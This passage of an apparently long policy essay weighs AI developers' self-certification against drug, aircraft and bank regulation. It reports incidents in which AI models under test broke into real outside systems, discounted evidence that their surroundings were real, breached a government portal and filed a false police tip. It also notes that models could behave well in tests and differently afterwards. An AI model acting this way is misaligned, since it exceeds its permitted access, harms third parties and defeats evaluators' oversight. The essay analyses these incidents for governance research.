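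Other developers then found similar problems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

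The incidents expose a weakness in frameworks that focus on misuse of a finished model. The developers caused harm while testing for danger, before anyone had judged the results. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing on people, but no equivalent body reviews a dangerous AI test before it starts.

Some victims also learned of the incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*.

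California's reporting rule may not have helped, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the definition, even if it is the kind of near miss a regulator would want to know about. The state can also use other laws, and in November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

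The incidents may become the first real test of the European Commission's new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model on the market but not the experiments that led to the break-ins.

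Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that does not. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, and treating each disclosure as a mark against the company would reward developers that do not look.

### Self-correction or self-interest?

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that most of this information is public because developers released it. Anthropic gave METR access, allowed it to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and within a week announced that Anthropic had met its own threshold. The company keeps old versions of its policy online with a list of changes. In October 2024 it listed cases in which it had broken the first version. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.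 Boeing, by comparison, did not tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

Critics can cite the same record. After the late tests, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. The company said short deadlines had led to rushed work, which may well be true, but a bank that missed a deadline for validating its risk model could not grant itself a longer one. Anthropic also replaced the entry-level research threshold soon after it became hard to rule out that its models had reached it. By the time they reached the higher threshold, the policy no longer required the company to stop and wait for safeguards.

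Not all the revisions favoured the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer. In July it required itself to disclose each redaction in a report's public version. But in the same update it stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees.

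Broadly, Anthropic has strengthened its procedures for disclosure and review while weakening its commitments to delay. In theory, a company acting in its own interest would do this, because a delay harms its business far more than a review. But by the collective action argument, a well-meaning developer that feared less careful rivals would also keep its commitments to disclosure and review and make its commitments to delay conditional. We therefore can't tell from the revisions alone which motive mattered more.

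A developer's attitude to binding rules is a better test of why it weakened its promises. A developer that did so only because of competition should welcome a law that makes everyone delay, while one that wanted to avoid the burden of delaying should oppose it. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge all developers, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. This is only weak evidence that competition was its reason, since SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing. Its response to a law that could halt its own models would be stronger evidence.

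The motive may not matter much for regulation. In either case, the company has decided not to bind itself unconditionally to a strict standard of its own, so a government that relies on the company's framework cannot count on such a standard always applying.

### The US interventions of June 2026

The US government instead intervened in particular releases without first publishing a standard. The June executive order proposed a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

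On June 12, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. They became available again on July 1. Fable returned with new safeguards that limited what it could do and more often passed requests to weaker models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

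The Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that companies must now expect retaliation if they decline voluntary tests, and that this is in some ways worse than a formal licence. The FDA must decide on technical grounds through an established process. In Anthropic's case, the institute says, the government gave its justification verbally, cited no expert evaluation, and lifted the controls after private negotiations. The institute also dislikes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to set clear criteria and limits.

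The administration can reply that no US law requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Export controls are a separate power, aimed at foreign access. One forced withdrawal and one delayed release do not prove that every developer needs approval. But a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight will probably ask the government before releasing its own. If the government's informal consent becomes necessary, the company is in much the same position as if it needed a licence, but nobody outside can see what the government examined or appeal against its decision.

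The episode also leaves open whether the government had closed the expertise gap. According to the Cato Institute, the claim that users could get around Fable's safeguards came from another private entity, and officials had earlier tested the model and assured Anthropic that it was safe. If this is accurate, the government could withdraw a model but depended on companies to tell it when to do so. The new safeguards may have made Fable safer, but outsiders can't tell without a published evaluation.

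Controls on release also come late for the danger that METR studied. Anthropic's researchers were using unreleased models to build the next ones, and METR found that the date most employees gained access to a model was more informative than the date of its public launch. A model that a government first sees 30 days before release may already have been speeding up the company's research for months. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though the developers write those summaries themselves.

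## Arguments from analogy: how far the precedents carry over to AI

Because there is little evidence on AI developers' own rules, much of the debate rests on experts who compare AI with industries that have longer records. These comparisons are weaker evidence than measurements, because an expert who compares AI with medicines chooses which similarities to count, while a researcher who studies loan records can find that her expectations were wrong. A finding from another industry also applies to AI only if its cause is present there too. German banks understated risk where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, so one should expect the same of AI developers where a lower estimate of danger saves them money. If the banks had understated risk only because they were bad at statistics, we could infer little about AI from their record.

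The main published comparisons date from 2024 and could not have been fitted to the events of 2026, so those events provide a modest check on them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, listed unauthorised use inside the company under one of its five main challenges. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warned that developing a model can be risky even before its release. In 2026, models under test broke into real systems, and unreleased models sped up Anthropic's research. But both works listed many possible problems, so some were likely to come true.

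### What drug approval gets companies to do

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to veto the next step. The regulator can insist on well-run tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company runs more tests than it otherwise would because it needs the approval.

A drug company that deceives the FDA about one drug also endangers its profits from later ones, and drug companies earn more from their newest medicines than from older ones. Suppose that hiding a flaw would earn a company $100 million and that the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering it. Hiding the flaw doesn't pay if discovery would cost the company more than $1 billion in profits from later drugs. An AI developer that releases several models a year would similarly have a lot to lose.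 But the threat wouldn't deter a developer that believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals, because that one release could be worth more than all the later ones.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also argues that approval rules create knowledge. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If so, part of the apparent expertise gap is ignorance that companies share with the regulator, and a rule can reduce it. Anthropic's staff, for example, disagreed about how much of their recent acceleration came from AI. A regulator with a veto could have required the company to run experiments on that question.

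The history is less one-sided than this suggests. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and statistics, and cancer researchers shaped its approach to phased drug trials. Requiring proof helps when scientists have a way to supply it or can soon develop one. Otherwise, companies may produce documents that only look like proof.

The AI Now Institute also wants developers to demonstrate benefits, since a regulator cannot tell whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the public gets in return. Benefits are easiest to test for a particular use. A trial can show whether a tool that reads X-rays finds more tumours than doctors do, but the maker of a general-purpose model seldom claims anything so specific. The institute therefore thinks drug-style approval fits AI applications better than the models underneath them. It suggests looking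 to financial regulators' treatment of system-wide risks for ways to regulate the models. Limiting the drug analogy to applications largely leaves out catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product.

### Where AI differs from a medicine

A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of people who took it. An AI model, however, can change when a developer or customer trains it further or connects it to software that gives it new abilities. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is then unclear when the altered model needs a new approval, or whether earlier test results still apply to it.

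Drug regulators also know where to look for most harms. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard indicators for measuring the damage and estimating how often it will occur. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of such indicators for catastrophic AI risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Experts can describe some of the dangers but can't estimate how likely they are, and there are others that nobody has thought of yet.

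Testing can miss both kinds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, has the same weakness, because testers look for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell add that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which no drug can do.

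Approval at release may also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, whereas a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. The regulator might therefore need to approve large training runs as well as releases. It could at least detect these runs, because they need large data centres.

The FDA is a poor precedent for overseeing AI models after release. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies on drugs the agency approved in 2008. The AI Now Institute similarly finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. AI models keep changing after release, so an AI regulator would need more power at that stage than the FDA has.

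Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. US drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and took decades to develop its veto and trial standards. Companies were free to go elsewhere, but this didn't cause a race to the bottom. European drug regulators, once laxer than the FDA, moved towards its standards. A government could therefore start with reporting duties and learn what to require. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the weakness of this plan, which is that the government might not learn about a catastrophic risk until it causes a catastrophe.

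### A certificate for each model

*Certified Safe* adapts the way the FAA approves aircraft designs. It imagines a new federal agency that would deal only with models trained on more than a set amount of computing power. The process would have five steps:

1. Before training begins, the developer applies for permission. It describes the planned model, its security measures and the abilities it expects the model to have.
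2. During training, the developer tests the model at intervals and compares the results with its forecasts. The agency can halt training if the model becomes far more capable than expected.
3. Meanwhile, the agency draws up the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. The developer runs the experiments. The agency, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of them.
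5. The agency issues a certificate that states where and how the developer may use the model. It keeps checking the model after release and can order a recall.

The forecasts are the most useful idea here for a regulator with little expertise. The regulator can compare a forecast with a result without understanding how the model works, and repeated surprises would show that the developer doesn't understand it well either. A developer could protect itself by making vague forecasts, so the regulator would have to insist on narrow ones. Deliberately high forecasts are less of a problem, because they would bring stricter security requirements.

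*Certified Safe* also suggests that the agency not tell the developer which experiments it will repeat. If the developer has misreported five of 200 experiments and the agency repeats 20, the agency has about a 41 percent chance of repeating at least one of the five. A developer that knew which 20 the agency would repeat would misreport only the others.

The analogy is weakest at the third step. Aircraft rules are specific. For instance, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Nobody can yet write comparable rules for AI, and *Certified Safe* accepts that this may be the most troubling problem.

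It also overstates how well FAA certification works. It cites the very low number of deaths on US airlines as evidence, but design flaws cause few accidents, and the same process approved the 737 MAX. The FAA could have imposed a special condition on the MAX's new software if its specialists had known what the software did. An AI regulator that relied on developers to point out unusual features could fail in the same way.

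### Broad principles or detailed rules

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, which don't require the missing list. A developer would decide how to make its model safe and then submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Regulators would need wide powers to correct poor practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices.

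The case for regulating by broad principles is strongest where nobody knows which precautions work, because a detailed rule might have no effect or might stop developers from adopting something better. Companies can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. Broad principles are harder to evade, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain of what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues think the leading AI developers are rich enough to cope with that uncertainty, though a start-up might not be.

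Nuclear power gives some support to the claim that AI developers must supply the details of safety rules for now, even though US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues note that these regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the developers.

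Schuett and colleagues say they would consider more detailed rules if there were good precautions that policymakers could specify, if outsiders could invent precautions about as well as developers do, and if legal certainty were a priority. They also admit that developers' conflict of interest is a reason both for and against principles, since developers might look for loopholes in rules or abuse the freedom that principles give them.

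Their plan depends on governments building expertise quickly. If regulators accept safety cases they cannot judge, the principle becomes self-certification with extra paperwork.

### The case against prior approval

The Cato Institute expects any power to block AI models to lead to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. It considers political retaliation a particular danger because models produce text and images, so an official who dislikes a model's output could find a safety reason to block it. The FDA precedent offers little guidance on this problem because medicines don't produce text or images. The institute also objects to restricting models for their general capability or computing power rather than for a specific risk.

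Critics more often complain that approval slows progress. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Approval can also protect established companies, which can more easily afford it. Supporters largely concede this. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition, and *Certified Safe* mentions subsidies for smaller firms.

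These objections don't all support the same remedy. If standards are too vague, a government can write clearer ones, as the Cato Institute asks Congress to do. But if Schuett and colleagues are right that nobody yet knows what a detailed standard should contain, clearer rules written now will often be wrong. Until the science improves, legislators have to choose between vague rules and mistaken ones. Leaving everything to developers doesn't avoid this choice, because their own thresholds have also been vague, and they can revise them without anyone's approval.

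A government can also combine approval with the measures critics often prefer, such as lawsuits or a general duty of care. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval operates alongside these measures in many industries, including medicine.

### Seven features compared

A useful comparison has to separate how badly AI developers would judge their own products from how well a regulator would do instead. The last column of the table mainly concerns the first question.

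| Feature | Airliner designs | Banks' loan-risk models | New drugs | Frontier AI | AI self-certification looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a public standard? | Detailed rules | A formula and rules for the models | Proof of safety and benefit in trials | Broad duties; developers set most thresholds | More dangerous |
| How often do outcomes reveal wrong estimates? | Rarely, through accidents | Every year, across thousands of loans | Often in trials; later for rare side effects | Often for small failures, almost never for catastrophes | More dangerous |
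| Can others repeat the tests? | Yes, at great expense | Yes, with the bank's data | Yes, but slowly | Yes, quickly, if they have access | Safer, given access |
| Who bears the loss? | Passengers and the maker | Shareholders first, then the public | Patients, and the maker through lawsuits | Potentially everyone | More dangerous |
| How many firms are there? | Two dominate | Thousands, though few use their own models | Hundreds | A handful | Slightly more dangerous, and less necessary |
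| How fast does the product change? | Over decades | Over years | Hardly at all | Every few months | More dangerous, but so does slow approval |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes | No, but banks can add capital | Yes, though patients have already taken it | Quickly if the developer hosts it; not if others have copies | Safer only for hosted models |

German banks at least had to estimate a quantity that regulators had defined, but when there is no public standard, an AI developer helps decide what to measure.

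Whether developers can correct their mistakes by observing outcomes depends on what a catastrophe would look like. If it would be a larger version of failures they already see, such as agents working around restrictions, they have plenty to learn from, and the comparison with banks is fairly encouraging. But if the danger comes from abilities that appear only in a more powerful model, years of small failures will give little warning.

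The loss from an AI disaster could easily exceed what a developer could pay. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it. In the worked example of delegation, a firm that bore such a small share of the loss was so biased that its knowledge was useless to the regulator. A developer's executives and staff would also suffer in a global disaster, which gives them a personal reason to be careful that a banker who misjudges a loan may lack. But it doesn't make them give everyone else's losses the same weight as their own.

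The small number of leading AI developers helps the regulator more than it helps the case for self-certification. An agency could station inspectors at every leading developer, which would be impossible with thousands of banks. But the agency would also have fewer companies to compare. German researchers caught banks' underestimates of risk partly because several banks had assessed the same borrower, whereas AI developers mostly assess their own models.

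Developers' best argument is speed. Suppose an agency had taken ten months, the FDA's goal for most standard applications, to review Claude Opus 4.6 after its announcement on February 5, 2026. Anthropic would have published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 more than two months before the agency finished. The public would have gone without the older model's benefits during the review, and the agency would have learned mainly about an outdated product.

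Rules also become outdated quickly. The best AI model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but by late 2023, according to *Certified Safe*, a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a common test. A legal threshold based on a model's size or computing power can therefore soon miss capable models. In the theory of delegation, a minimum standard set far too high also does more harm than having none.

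But how long certification takes depends partly on how the process is designed. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency plan its tests during training, which takes several months anyway, and check results as they arrive. A released model could usually stay online while the developer fixed safety faults and, if the change was significant, while the agency repeated some tests. Rapid change also weakens self-certification, because a developer's judgement in February may no longer hold in September.

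Recall is easier for some AI models than for any medicine. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude Fable and restored it within three weeks. A developer that can switch off a model can tolerate more mistakes, if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. This doesn't apply to a model that others have downloaded or stolen. The Cato Institute also points out that recalls can disrupt businesses around the world that depend on the model.

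Tests on AI models can be repeated and hosted models can be recalled quickly, which supports letting developers release hosted models early while outsiders check them. These advantages help little against a sudden or irreversible disaster. For catastrophic risks, self-certification by AI developers looks more dangerous than self-certification by banks. Banks had a public formula, yearly feedback and shareholders' own money at stake, and still produced biased estimates.

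### Predictions and what would contradict them

The best-supported prediction, which comes from the bank evidence, is that if developers continue to judge their models against their own thresholds, their errors should mostly favour themselves, especially where crossing a threshold would be expensive. An outside team with full access could test this by repeating a dozen assessments. If errors were equally likely in either direction, ten or more of the twelve would favour the developer only about 2 percent of the time. A roughly even split would count against the prediction.

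If a law required the same costly safeguards for every frontier model, whatever risk its developer reported, developers would no longer save money by underestimating risk, so their estimates should become less biased. Bank regulators used the same reasoning when they introduced the output floor. If the underestimates stayed just as large, the cause would more likely be optimism or poor methods, and governments should spend more on the science of testing and less on changing incentives.

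Gujarat's auditors reported pollution more accurately under a system of random checks, so AI developers would probably report known dangers more accurately if an agency repeated randomly chosen tests. To find out whether the threat of checking matters, the agency could announce that it will repeat one random half of the tests, then repeat the other half without warning. Equally accurate reports for both halves would suggest that the threat made no difference. Even if repeating tests improves reporting, it would probably do little to uncover dangers that nobody has listed.

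A government might also gain a veto over AI models without hiring enough people to use it well. It would then probably rarely refuse a model unless a company or the press had already raised the alarm. The history of the FAA and the theory of overloaded regulators both support this prediction, as does the government's apparent reliance on a private company's warning about Claude Fable. A small agency that regularly found serious dangers missing from developers' own reports would be good evidence against it.

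The AI Now Institute's argument implies that a veto would lead developers to invent better tests, at least if the regulator demanded proof without prescribing the method. If developers were still submitting much the same tests after several years, the drug precedent would have failed in the respect its supporters value most. This prediction is less certain than the one about bias because it relies on the history of a single industry, where outside scientists also played a large part.

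Critics of approval predict that if reviews take longer than the gap between new models, developers will keep models in internal use for longer and fewer new companies will reach the frontier. Steady entry by new companies and no increase in the time between training and release would count against this prediction. A fall in the number of companies would be harder to interpret, since the rising cost of training could also cause it.

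Developers' best hope is that catastrophes would develop from failures they can already see. If so, serious incidents should mostly resemble earlier ones, and companies that share their records should have fewer serious incidents. A severe incident of a kind no developer had tested for would be strong evidence against that view. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face arose from a safety test, but the incidents other developers then disclosed were much like it.
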